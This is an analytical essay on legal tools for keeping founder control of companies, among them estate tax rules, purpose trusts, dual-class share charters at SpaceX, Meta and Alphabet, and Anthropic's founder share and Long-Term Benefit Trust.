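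Under that section of the U.S. Code, a founder who keeps the right to vote transferred shares, "directly or indirectly", is treated as keeping the enjoyment of those shares if the company is a controlled corporation. The tax code defines this term more broadly than stock exchanges do. A company qualifies if the founder, alone or with others, owned or could vote at least 20% of its total voting power at some point after the gift and within three years of death. Shares belonging to certain relatives and trusts count towards the 20%. Giving up the votes on one's deathbed does not avoid the rule, because the law treats that as a new transfer and covers transfers made within three years of death.

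The estate tax can be very large because the estate must include the shares at their value when the founder dies. If she gave away shares worth $5 million and they were worth $2 billion at her death, a 40% tax on them would be about $800 million.

The word "indirectly" covers many arrangements. The IRS applied the section to a man who had put his shares into a partnership and kept the right to vote them as its general partner. Greenleaf Trust warns against letting the founder vote as trustee, trust director or agent, or cast the deciding vote when others are deadlocked. It advises drafters to expressly forbid all of these rather than rely on the fiduciary duties of the other people involved.

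The common answer is to give away nonvoting shares. For example, the company issues nine nonvoting shares for every voting one, and the founder gives the nonvoting shares to the trust. This removes 90% of the value and nearly all the future growth from her estate, while she keeps every vote. Section 2036(b) doesn't apply because she retains no right to vote the shares she transferred. The drafting history supports this reading. A 1976 version of the law referred to votes in "retained stock", and Congress replaced it two years later with wording about the transferred property.

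When she dies, the government taxes the voting shares as part of her estate. But they represent only a tenth of the value, and her will can leave them to the same perpetual trust. Her daughter could then direct the trust's votes for life without triggering section 2036(b), which applies only to property that the deceased had transferred. Section 2036(b) therefore affects when a founder hands over votes, and to whom, much more than whether a family can keep them.

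### Compounding and control

One dollar growing untaxed at 5% a year becomes about $131 in a century. If the family pays a 40% tax on three transfers during that time, it keeps 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the $131. That leaves about $28, regardless of when the transfers happen.

The tax exemption is worth that much only to a family that spends nothing, and most families spend. If payouts cut the trust's growth to 3%, the untaxed dollar becomes only about $19, less than a family that spends nothing has after paying tax three times. In an economy that has also grown 131-fold, $131 buys no more influence than the original dollar did.

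Votes do not compound, so a share with ten votes still has ten after its price rises a hundredfold. Tax can reduce a family's votes if it forces the family to sell shares, but it may take a long time to end control. Suppose a family owns 30% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and all other shares have one. The family starts with 81% of the votes. If it pays the tax on each transfer by selling 40% of its holding, and the shares it sells drop to one vote, it still has 55% of the votes after two transfers and falls below half, to 41%, only after the third. A family that could pay from other wealth, or by selling nonvoting shares, might lose no votes.

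### Trusts without beneficiaries

A purpose trust has no descendants to support, so it appeals to a founder who cares more about what a company does than about who profits from it. But it also leaves nobody with an obvious reason to sue a disobedient trustee. Common-law courts therefore usually refused to enforce purpose trusts, except charitable ones, which a public official such as the attorney general could enforce. Modern statutes let the founder name an enforcer to hold the trustee to the purpose.

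Many American states based their trust rules on a model code designed for small private purposes. Gary (2025) explains in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* that the code is unsuitable for owning a business because it limits how long a trust can last and lets a court take away property that it thinks the trust's purpose does not need. Delaware removed both provisions. Its law allows a trust for any purpose that is "not impossible of attainment" and leaves most of the design to the founder.

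The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* expanded that freedom in August 2025. People with a particular interest in the trust's purpose can ask a court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but the trust document can take this right away. It can also give one person exclusive standing to enforce the trust and relieve the enforcer of fiduciary duties. A founder could therefore create a trust that votes a company's shares forever and that only one friendly person can take to court. This is probably the weakest accountability in any of these statutes, although a careful founder could use the same freedom to appoint several independent enforcers.

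Oregon requires more structure. Gary helped draft its 2019 law after Organically Grown Company had to use a Delaware trust. The company is a produce distributor whose founders wanted to retire without selling to an outsider. Oregon's stewardship trust can serve only a business purpose. A committee of at least three people votes the shares, a trustee holds legal title, and an enforcer monitors both. All of them are fiduciaries, and the statute, as FlawFinder reproduces it, bars anyone from serving in more than one of these roles. The committee can remove the enforcer but cannot choose the replacement unless the trust document allows it. The trust's terms can change only if the committee and the enforcers agree unanimously.

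Employees, farmers, customers, investors and community allies elect the members of the committee of Organically Grown's trust. The company checks that voters are committed, and employees must have worked there for three years and pass a written test on the company's governance and mission. These elections give outsiders a regular way to replace the people in control, which neither Delaware nor Oregon law requires.

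Unusually, even when a Cayman Islands STAR trust (named after the Special Trusts Alternative Regime) has beneficiaries, only its enforcer can enforce it, as Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) explains. This suits a founder who wants to support heirs but keep them from interfering with the company. Peedom's *STAR enforcer* (2025) defends the role and describes an enforcer who sought costs from beneficiaries whose conduct had been expensive for the trust. However, Carey Olsen, a law firm that handles trust disputes, reports that they are increasing as later generations of heirs reconsider structures that are now decades old.

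Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, is the best-known American example of a purpose trust that controls a business. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family divided the company between two owners. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, about 2% of the shares. The other 98%, nonvoting stock worth around $3 billion, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on protecting the environment. Fortune (2022) reported that relatives and close advisers would oversee the trust, which approves board appointments and changes to the charter.

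According to Fast Company Middle East, Patagonia's trust can remove the chief executive if the board fails to act, and an independent protector enforces the trust's purpose. The company expects the trust to keep to that purpose because it has no individual beneficiaries and can never sell the stock. In its announcement, reported in Fibre2Fashion's *US firm Patagonia's founder gives company away to protect the planet* (2022), the company promised that there would never be any "deviation from the intent of the founder".

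A second article in Fortune (2022) objected that the family had given away the profits but kept control. That is a fair description of the structure, though the family did give away $3 billion in shares. The arrangement is only four years old, so it is too early to know how trustees who never met Chouinard would interpret his intent.

### What constrains the trustees

The trustees of an ordinary family trust must be loyal to the beneficiaries, treat them fairly and invest with care. If the trustees fail, beneficiaries can sue, and a court can remove a trustee or order compensation. This gives unhappy relatives considerable leverage when a family disagrees about selling the company.

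Delaware lets the founder weaken nearly all of these duties. The trust document can lower the trustee's standard of care and keep beneficiaries from learning about their interests for a period, which makes it hard for them to complain. An instruction to keep the founder's shares also waives the duty to diversify. If the shares then collapse, the beneficiaries have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. But no document can excuse a trustee's own wilful misconduct or stop a court from removing a trustee for it.

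These duties protect the family rather than the public. If trustees replaced an AI company's directors to stop a profitable but dangerous release, beneficiaries who lost money could accuse them of disloyalty. Delaware law lets the founder prevent this by authorizing socially responsible investment regardless of financial performance. She would have to include this authorization when writing the trust document or persuade others to add it later.

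### Changing or ending the trust

Besides suing, beneficiaries under English law can end a trust and take the property, whatever the settlor wanted, if they are all adults of sound mind and together own the whole benefit of the trust. The rule is named after *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), in which a man had left East India Company stock in trust for his great-nephew, with the income to accumulate until the great-nephew turned 25. He asked for the stock at 21, and the court let him have it.

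The rule works well against a trust for a few living people, but a dynasty trust always has beneficiaries who are children or not yet born and so cannot consent. English courts can approve a change on their behalf if it benefits them, but living relatives cannot end the trust on their own. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to invoke the rule.

American law gives more weight to the settlor's wishes. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), the highest court in Massachusetts refused to give a son his inheritance before the age his father had chosen, although nobody else had any claim to it. Most states now follow some version of this rule, under which beneficiaries cannot end a trust early if it still has a material purpose to serve. Cronan notes that South Dakota has put the rule into its statutes. A founder can make it much harder for her descendants to sell the company by stating that keeping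 it under the trust's control is a material purpose.

Courts can also change a trust in circumstances the settlor did not expect. South Dakota allows this if the change would further the settlor's purposes. Cronan favours wider use of such powers but worries that, if the rules on modification are only defaults, lawyers will write clauses into new trusts that exclude them. Cronan therefore argues that legislatures should make the rules mandatory.

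Delaware law is especially protective of a trust's purpose. A court may not alter that purpose unless it has become unlawful or the trust no longer serves any valid one (Justia, *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts*, 2023). While the settlor is alive, however, the trust can adopt almost any term that would be lawful in a new trust, provided she and the other necessary parties agree. The trust is therefore easiest to change while the settlor can still explain what she meant, and harder to change after her death, when its terms are more likely to be out of date.

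### How far a founder can bind people a century later

Delaware's stated policy is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of disposition", and its law gives a founder a good chance of keeping a block of shares together for a hundred years. Gary argues for using a purpose trust on practical grounds. Future owners can repeal a company's public-spirited charter, but a purpose trust prevents anyone from becoming an owner with that power. It also removes the temptation to sell, since none of the people in charge would receive the proceeds.

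Trustees might also abandon a founder's aims for reasons other than money. They might want prestige, secure jobs for their friends or a quiet life, or sincerely conclude that the purpose now requires something the founder would have hated. Courts would give them room to do so, because when a Delaware trust document leaves a decision to a trustee's discretion, the court treats the decision as proper unless the trustee has abused that discretion.

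Legislatures can also intervene. Delaware's 2025 act on purpose trusts applies to trusts "whenever created", so it changed the rules for trusts set up years earlier. The act mostly gave founders more freedom, and changing who can sue is a smaller step than ending a trust or taking away its votes. Still, the act makes it less certain that AI founders' trusts would escape a future reform just because they already existed.

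A founder's instructions are most likely to survive when they require little judgment. Trustees in 2126 will understand an order never to sell the shares, or a rule that a majority of the committee elects new members. An order to vote for whatever keeps the company's AI safe will give them much more freedom, because they will decide what counts as safe. A perpetual trust is therefore better at preserving a method of choosing who holds power than at preserving the founder's aims for that power. If trustees choose their own successors and the trust document lets only one enforcer sue, the public could have trustees who have drifted from the founder's aims and whom almost nobody can remove.

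## Company charters: high-vote shares and how they pass to heirs

Even a perpetual trust keeps a founder's extra votes only if the company's charter lets them survive the transfer. A founder's extra votes can pass to heirs at Meta and at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, but at Alphabet they lapse when the founders die.

### How small a controlling stake can be

If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the company's shares for a majority of the votes. That threshold is about 9.1% with the usual ten votes per share, 4.8% with 20 and just under 2% with 50.

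If a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company in shares that carry *k* votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder has *kf*/(*kf* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. A founder who owns 20% of the company in ten-vote shares therefore has about 71% of the votes.

Early investors and employees often hold high-vote shares, so the founder needs more shares to have a majority of the votes. But high-vote shares usually convert into ordinary ones when sold, which gives the remaining high-vote holders a larger portion of the votes over time. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder has ten high-vote shares and early investors have 20, each carrying ten votes, while the public has 70 ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder starts with 27% of the votes and has 53% once the investors have sold all their shares, without buying any more.

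High-vote shares convert to one-vote shares when sold, so an heir who sells them gives up influence, and a rival cannot buy the extra votes.

### What ends the extra votes

Whether a family can keep control depends largely on the charter's permitted transfers, the ones that don't trigger conversion. A narrow list covers only transfers that leave the founder voting the shares, such as one to the founder's own trust. A broad list also covers transfers to relatives, to trusts that relatives run, and sometimes to charities. Some charters also let a founder choose someone outside the family to take over the votes when the founder dies.

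Sunset clauses limit how long this control lasts by ending the extra votes that high-vote shares carry. A time-based sunset takes effect on a fixed date. Groupon's did so in 2016, five years after the company went public. An ownership sunset applies when the high-vote shares, or the founder's holding, fall below a set fraction of the company. Yelp had both a seven-year sunset and an ownership sunset set at a tenth of all shares, and the ownership sunset took effect first. Other sunsets apply when the founder dies or becomes incapacitated, often after a delay of some months, or when the founder leaves the company's leadership.

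For control to outlive a founder, the charter has to permit a transfer to heirs or a trust and have no sunset that the founder's death would trigger, as it usually would a departure sunset. Heirs can still inherit control under a time-based sunset, but only for the years that remain. Under an ownership sunset, they keep control only if they hold a large enough block together.

Whether control reaches the grandchildren depends on whether the people who receive the shares can make permitted transfers of their own. If they can, the extra votes may never lapse; otherwise, the votes last for one more lifetime. This matters less with a perpetual trust, because the trust doesn't end and a single transfer to it may be enough.

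### SpaceX

SpaceX went public in June 2026, four months after it acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public would buy Class A shares with one vote each, while Musk would hold most of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. SpaceX later announced that the underwriters had bought all the extra shares their option allowed, which, by the registration statement's figures, left Musk with about 82.3% of the votes and about 46% of the shares.

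Some of this voting power comes from shares that Musk has not yet earned. In early 2026 the board granted him about 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares. A billion of them vest in stages as SpaceX's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but only if the company also establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on further targets for market value and on data centres in space. Musk can vote all of these shares before they vest. They carry about a fifth of the company's votes, though he would have a large majority without them.

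Musk has protection beyond his ten votes per share. SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation* signed on June 15, lets Class B shareholders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. All shareholders together elect the remaining directors, and Musk currently has enough votes to choose those as well.

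The separate vote makes the one-eleventh threshold almost irrelevant. If Musk sold shares while the other Class B shareholders kept theirs, he could go down to about 12% of the company and still win a vote of all shareholders. But to choose most of the board, he needs only a majority of the Class B shares, which he would still have with less than 4% of the company. If the others sold too, he would need even less.

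The charter also names Musk as chairman and chief executive, if he is willing to serve. Removing him from either post, or from the board, requires a majority of the Class B votes. He holds more than nine-tenths of those votes, so he would have to vote for his own removal. Because this clause applies only to Musk, his successors could inherit the right to choose most of the directors but would not be guaranteed either post.

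The SpaceX charter has no sunset clause for Class B shares. They convert only when a holder chooses to convert them or transfers them to someone outside a permitted list, which covers spouses, former spouses, parents, grandparents, descendants, siblings and siblings' descendants. Anyone who receives shares this way can make permitted transfers in turn, and the charter then defines family in relation to the new holder. A son of Musk's could leave shares to his former wife, who could leave them to her children from a later marriage, and the shares would still carry ten votes each.

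A trust qualifies if its trustees are relatives, other eligible shareholders, professional trustees or people whom any of these appointed. It can benefit the family or serve a "charitable or noncharitable purpose" that an eligible shareholder initially defined. That wording seems to fit the purpose trusts that Delaware and Oregon allow, so Musk could leave control of SpaceX to a professional trust company with instructions about settling Mars, for example. A tax-exempt nonprofit also qualifies if eligible shareholders, their relatives or their permitted entities choose most of its board. The company's directors can approve other estate-planning transfers in advance.

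SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, and Texas law makes its directors hard to sue. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually because the directors won't. SpaceX's bylaws use a 2025 Texas law to restrict these suits to shareholders who, alone or together, own at least 3% of the company, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Antonio Gracias, through the funds he manages, is the only director or executive besides Musk with a stake that large. Shareholders who reach 3% must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

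SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court. Mandatory arbitration in Houston, which critics often mention, applies only if another court makes a final decision not to transfer a dispute to the Business Court. Shareholders can't bring class actions in either forum, and they give up the right to a jury. For someone with a few hundred shares, suing alone would rarely be worth the cost. SpaceX acknowledges that courts might refuse to enforce some of these terms, and its claim that a state court can hear certain federal securities cases is untested.

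These rules concern disputes among investors, directors and managers. The charter states the company's purpose as any lawful business, and it gives no outsider a say over whether to release a Grok model. Outsiders have more influence through money. Lenders and government customers can't vote Musk out, but they can make some of his choices very expensive. US federal agencies supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and the company lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 while planning heavy spending on computing.

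In *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*, Moon (2026) reported in October that both companies had formed special committees to discuss the merger. It could leave Musk with 56% of the combined company's votes, according to Mullick (2026) in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*. That majority would be smaller than his current one at SpaceX, but it would also cover Tesla, where he has no high-vote shares.

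This time, outside shareholders could stop Musk from merging SpaceX with Tesla. The title of Chittum (2026), *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk*, suggests that the main obstacle may be Tesla's other investors. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reports that a deal would need support from the holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, and that the companies had not agreed on terms by December 3.

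### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta largely through high-vote shares. In 2025 he had about 61% of the votes with less than 14% of the shares, nearly all of which carried ten votes each. Meta's charter sets no time limit on these extra votes, and it allows certain estate-planning transfers without converting the shares to one-vote stock.

When Meta went public as Facebook in 2012, its prospectus warned that if Zuckerberg controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a successor of his choice. Its more recent annual reports state that his shares will go to the people or entities he has designated, but don't identify them.

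In 2016 Facebook proposed a plan that would probably have kept Mark Zuckerberg's heirs from inheriting control of the company. Facebook would issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth without losing control. In return, his high-vote shares would convert to ordinary shares if he stopped leading the company. Shareholders sued over the non-voting shares, and Facebook dropped the whole plan in September 2017, just before the trial. This protected the investors' voting power, but it also eliminated the conversion clause that would have limited his heirs.

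In October 2026, Fortune reported in a headline that Zuckerberg had told directors he might leave California because of a wealth tax, and that Meta had responded with a new class of stock. Depending on its terms, a new class could again let a founder give up ownership while keeping votes.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have a little over half the votes with roughly an eighth of the shares. Their heirs would inherit valuable shares but not control, because a holder's ten-vote shares convert to ordinary ones at death, including any in the holder's estate-planning trusts. Page and Brin can each leave voting control to the other, but then the shares convert nine months after the death.

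Alphabet has no departure sunset, so Page and Brin kept their votes when they gave up their executive posts in December 2019. They also have enough votes to approve a charter change if the board proposed one, so the death clause isn't completely secure. An attempt to remove it would probably lead to a lawsuit and might conflict with stock exchange rules.

| | SpaceX | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
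| Founders' votes | About 82% (2026) | About 61% (2025) | A little over half, between two founders (2025) |
| Founders' share of the equity | About 46% | Under 14% | About 12% |
| Time-based sunset | None | None | None |
| If a founder leaves the job | Extra votes continue | Extra votes continue | Extra votes continue |
| If a founder dies | Extra votes can pass to relatives, trusts and some nonprofits | Extra votes can pass to designated heirs within the charter's exceptions | Extra votes end, after nine months at most |

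### The dispute over founder control

Just before SpaceX's listing, the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel objected to its structure in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They argue that even if Musk is the best person to run the company, as some investors think, he could take an unfair share of the profits, sell most of his stake while keeping control, or spend his time elsewhere. His abilities might also decline with age, and they ask whether Musk, then 54, will still be the right leader at 74 or 84.

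If Musk died or became incapacitated, control of SpaceX would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages his trusts, and the prospectus doesn't disclose who those people are. According to the registration statement, he holds most of his shares through a revocable trust from 2003, which he can change or cancel while he is alive. He is its trustee. The trust has about 60% of the company's votes and two-thirds of the Class B shares, so whoever replaced him as trustee could control SpaceX. If several people replaced him, they would presumably have to agree on how to vote. The public doesn't know which arrangement he has chosen.

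Three days before SpaceX's shares were due to start trading, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large public pension funds, asked the company to adopt one vote per share (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Failing that, it wanted a sunset clause that would end the extra votes within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. It also objected to the separate election of most directors, the limits on lawsuits and the lack of a majority-independent board. SpaceX's June 15 charter contains no sunset clause.

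A seven-year sunset would have ended the extra votes in 2033, but it might not have ended Musk's control. If he still owned 46% of the company, he would have 46% of the votes, which is usually enough to win because many small shareholders don't vote. The same sunset at Meta would cut Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 61% to under 14%. A sunset therefore matters most when founders or their heirs have sold much of their stake.

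In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld (2026) defend founder control. Critics of dual-class shares often cite Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who warned in 1932 about companies whose managers did not own them. Tian and Sonnenfeld reply that the danger Berle and Means described came from scattered ownership, where millions of small shareholders were too weak to stop a hired executive who owned no stock from running the company as a private fiefdom. They argue that a controlling founder solves this problem because the founder has a great deal at stake and watches the managers.

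They also argue that critics underestimate exceptional people. Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and the founders of Alphabet used extra votes to fund bets that took a decade to pay off. Alphabet, for example, bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, many years before advanced AI earned much money. But Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $70 billion between 2020 and 2025, and shareholders who wanted to stop the spending could not outvote Zuckerberg. Even according to the article's own summary, many dual-class companies entrenched failure.

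The defence works fairly well for Musk today, because he owns nearly half of SpaceX and would suffer if it did badly. It is much weaker for someone who has kept only a 4% stake but still chooses the board. That person resembles the executive Berle and Means feared, except that shareholders have even less chance of removing them. An argument based on a founder's exceptional talent also doesn't justify letting the votes pass to relatives. A charter like Alphabet's would preserve most of what Tian and Sonnenfeld value, since founders could make long-term bets for the rest of their lives.

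Extra votes could also help the founder of an AI company hold back a dangerous model when other shareholders object, but they would protect a reckless founder equally well. None of these charters ties the extra votes to a duty to the public, and a founder competing with rivals may be less patient than a shareholder such as a pension fund.

### What exchanges and lawmakers allow

For about 60 years, the New York Stock Exchange refused to list companies whose shares carried unequal votes. It relented in the 1980s because of competition from other exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission tried to restrict such shares in 1988, but a federal court ruled in 1990 that the agency had exceeded its powers. The exchanges then adopted a compromise under which a listed company generally can't take votes away from its existing public shareholders, but a newly listing company can have almost any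 voting structure. Founders therefore have a strong incentive to settle the voting terms before their company goes public.

Once listed, a controlled company can skip several safeguards. Nasdaq doesn't require it to have a majority of independent directors, and people who aren't independent can sit on the committees that choose directors and set executive pay. At SpaceX, one committee does both jobs. The SpaceX registration statement lists Gracias as a member but describes only the other two members as independent. A federal rule still requires the audit committee to be independent. If nobody holds more than half the votes for directors any longer, the exemptions end after a transition period.

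The Council of Institutional Investors has asked the exchanges to require a seven-year sunset for new listings. An exchange that agreed would risk losing companies to its competitors. Congress could impose one rule on all exchanges, and the council has drafted a bill to do so.

A stock exchange can stop founders from passing the extra votes on high-vote shares to their heirs, as Hong Kong's does. Since 2018 it has let some companies list with high-vote shares, but only directors can hold them, and the extra votes end when the holder dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares to someone else.

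Britain has moved towards the American approach. In 2021 it allowed high-vote shares in its top listing category, but only for directors and only for five years. Rules that took effect in July 2024 removed the time limit for founders and other individuals. Institutions that invested before the listing can keep their extra votes for at most ten years. Regulators wanted to attract technology companies that might otherwise have listed in New York.

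The European Union's 2024 directive on multiple-vote shares requires member countries to pass laws by December 5, 2026 that let companies adopt these shares when they first join certain smaller trading venues. Countries must protect other shareholders, for example by capping the ratio of votes between classes. The directive allows but doesn't require them to end the extra votes after a fixed time, on a transfer, or when the original holder dies or retires. A founder's ability to leave control to heirs may therefore vary between member countries.

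### Competition for incorporations

States compete for companies much as they compete for trusts. Delaware had long dominated, but in January 2024 its Court of Chancery cancelled Musk's Tesla pay package, then worth about $56 billion, after finding that he had controlled the process for approving it. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas the next month, and Tesla followed in June. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025.

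Delaware, Texas and Nevada have since made their laws friendlier to controlling shareholders. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder to challenge a deal between a company and its controller if independent directors or disinterested shareholders approve it. Texas passed its law on the 3% threshold two months later. Nevada narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders the same year. It already protected directors from most lawsuits unless they had committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Several technology companies have reincorporated in Nevada, including Dropbox, whose founder controls it through high-vote shares.

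This competition among the three states affects what controllers can do without losing in court. It has little effect on how long control can last, because all three let high-vote shares last forever. In February 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court made it easier for companies to leave the state. In a case about TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, it held that judges should normally defer to the directors' decision, even though the move might protect the controlling shareholder from future lawsuits. Controllers can usually supply the votes such a move needs, so they have a large say in which state's law applies to them.

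## Company filings: Anthropic's founder share and its trust

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 with a structure unlike those of SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet. One special share gives its seven founders a majority of the general vote, however little of the company they own. A second special share lets a purpose trust choose most of the directors. The founders' share will end when enough of them have left, but the trust's share has no end date, so power should move from the founders to the trustees over time.

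### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's registration statement of October 26 describes five classes of common stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, a day before the registration took effect, repeats the terms of all five.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
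| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | The founders' company, which holds one share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds one share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Class N shares let Anthropic raise money from its suppliers without giving them votes. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share if its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies had bought about 313 million Class N shares for $26 billion. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund received another 846.8 million, or roughly 5% of the company.

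### The founders' share

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. The share lets the LLC vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust doesn't pick.

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes grows whenever Anthropic issues more Class A shares. If Class A shareholders have 17 billion votes, for instance, the Class F share has about 17.07 billion. The founders can therefore keep their majority with a far smaller stake than ten-vote shares would require.

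According to Lichtenberg, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion for all seven. If the fund's 846.8 million shares were 5% of the company, there were about 16.9 billion shares in total, and the founders owned roughly 10%. The offering and the sale to suppliers added 1.4 billion new shares, which reduced the founders' portion to about 9%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they all do so and nothing else changes, they will own about 1.8% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

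Lichtenberg reports that a founder can part with 98% of their shares and keep a say in how the LLC votes. If all seven founders did that, they would control the general vote with less than 0.2% of the company. For now they have more than 50.1% of that vote, because they can also vote their own Class A shares. Those add at least another 5% or so, giving the founders about 55% when they all vote together.

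The LLC votes as a majority of the founders decide. With seven members, a majority is four, so the Amodeis, who are siblings, need two others to agree with them. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so the public in effect decides. A deadlock can't happen when all seven founders vote yes or no. It is more likely after one founder has left, because the remaining six could split three to three.

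The share ends after the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders may hold the same power even as others leave. If the LLC counts a majority only among its remaining members, two people could cast 50.1% of the vote when three are left.

This rule lets the share outlast a typical founder's membership. Suppose each founder has an even chance of still being a member in 20 years, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least three remain is 77%. If each founder's chance is only 30%, the share still has a 35% chance of surviving. But the founders might leave together after a quarrel or a scandal, which would end the share sooner.

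Even so, the founders' control can't become hereditary the way Musk's can. A founder's child could inherit Class A shares but wouldn't count as one of the seven. The registration statement calls the founders the LLC's sole members "initially", which leaves room for others to join, but new members wouldn't count towards the minimum of three either. The founders might try to remove the expiry rule from the charter. Under Delaware law the board has to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, so directors chosen by the trust could block the change if they held a majority.

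### The trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a Delaware purpose trust. Its purpose matches the company's own, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trust once held 1,000 Class T shares, which a reverse split in September 2026 combined into one. The trustees get no income from the share, and Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that they can't sell it.

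Four of the five trustee seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs joined in October, shortly before an offering. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the offering to put growing pressure on the company's governance.

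Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and trustees now elect their own successors. Only Shah remains from the original group, so control of the trust has passed almost entirely to people the founders did not originally appoint. Three years is too short to show whether the trust's aims will also change.

The trust is supposed to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that only three of the four were in place in early October. The fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke any tie. So for at least four months he could have decided a vote that split the two groups, even though the trust had the right to elect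 a majority.

The offering changed how the board fills the fourth seat. According to Ortutay, the trust directly elects three directors, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, who may cast the deciding vote. But nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay says the founders are expected to control. According to Anthropic's filings, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, but this consent requirement seems to be an important exception.

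Class E may help settle disputes over such an appointment. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would receive special stock to break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### What the public can't see

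Several of the trust's most important terms depend on a trust agreement that Anthropic had not published when loops described the structure in October. The agreement governs who can enforce the trust and how shareholders can change it, and may contain further rules on choosing trustees. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit which directors the trust can appoint. The trust doesn't have to make its own public filings. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, also says the trust can fill the board and block major decisions under undisclosed terms.

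Anthropic explained some of these terms when it announced the trust. Its lawyers, Morley and colleagues, wrote that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Neither the company nor these shareholders represent the public. Anthropic also said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong.

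Removing the trust reportedly requires 85% of the shareholder vote. How hard that is depends on whether the Class F share counts. If it does, outside shareholders cannot remove the trust on their own because they have less than half the votes, while the founders would start with about 55% and need roughly two-thirds of everyone else's votes. If only economic ownership counts, the founders have about 9% and would need more than four-fifths of the other shares.

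These calculations lead to different conclusions about the trust's independence. Two-thirds of outside investors might well support founders who said the trust was blocking a profitable product. Persuading more than four-fifths would be much harder, especially when many small shareholders never vote.

### Who decides now, and in a dispute

As long as everyone agrees, the founders and the managers they work with run Anthropic. The founders win general shareholder votes, and Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director. The trust's influence comes mainly through its directors, though Anthropic's safety policy also gives it a role in reviewing risk reports. Under the charter in force before the offering, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice would give the trustees time to ask their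 directors to intervene.

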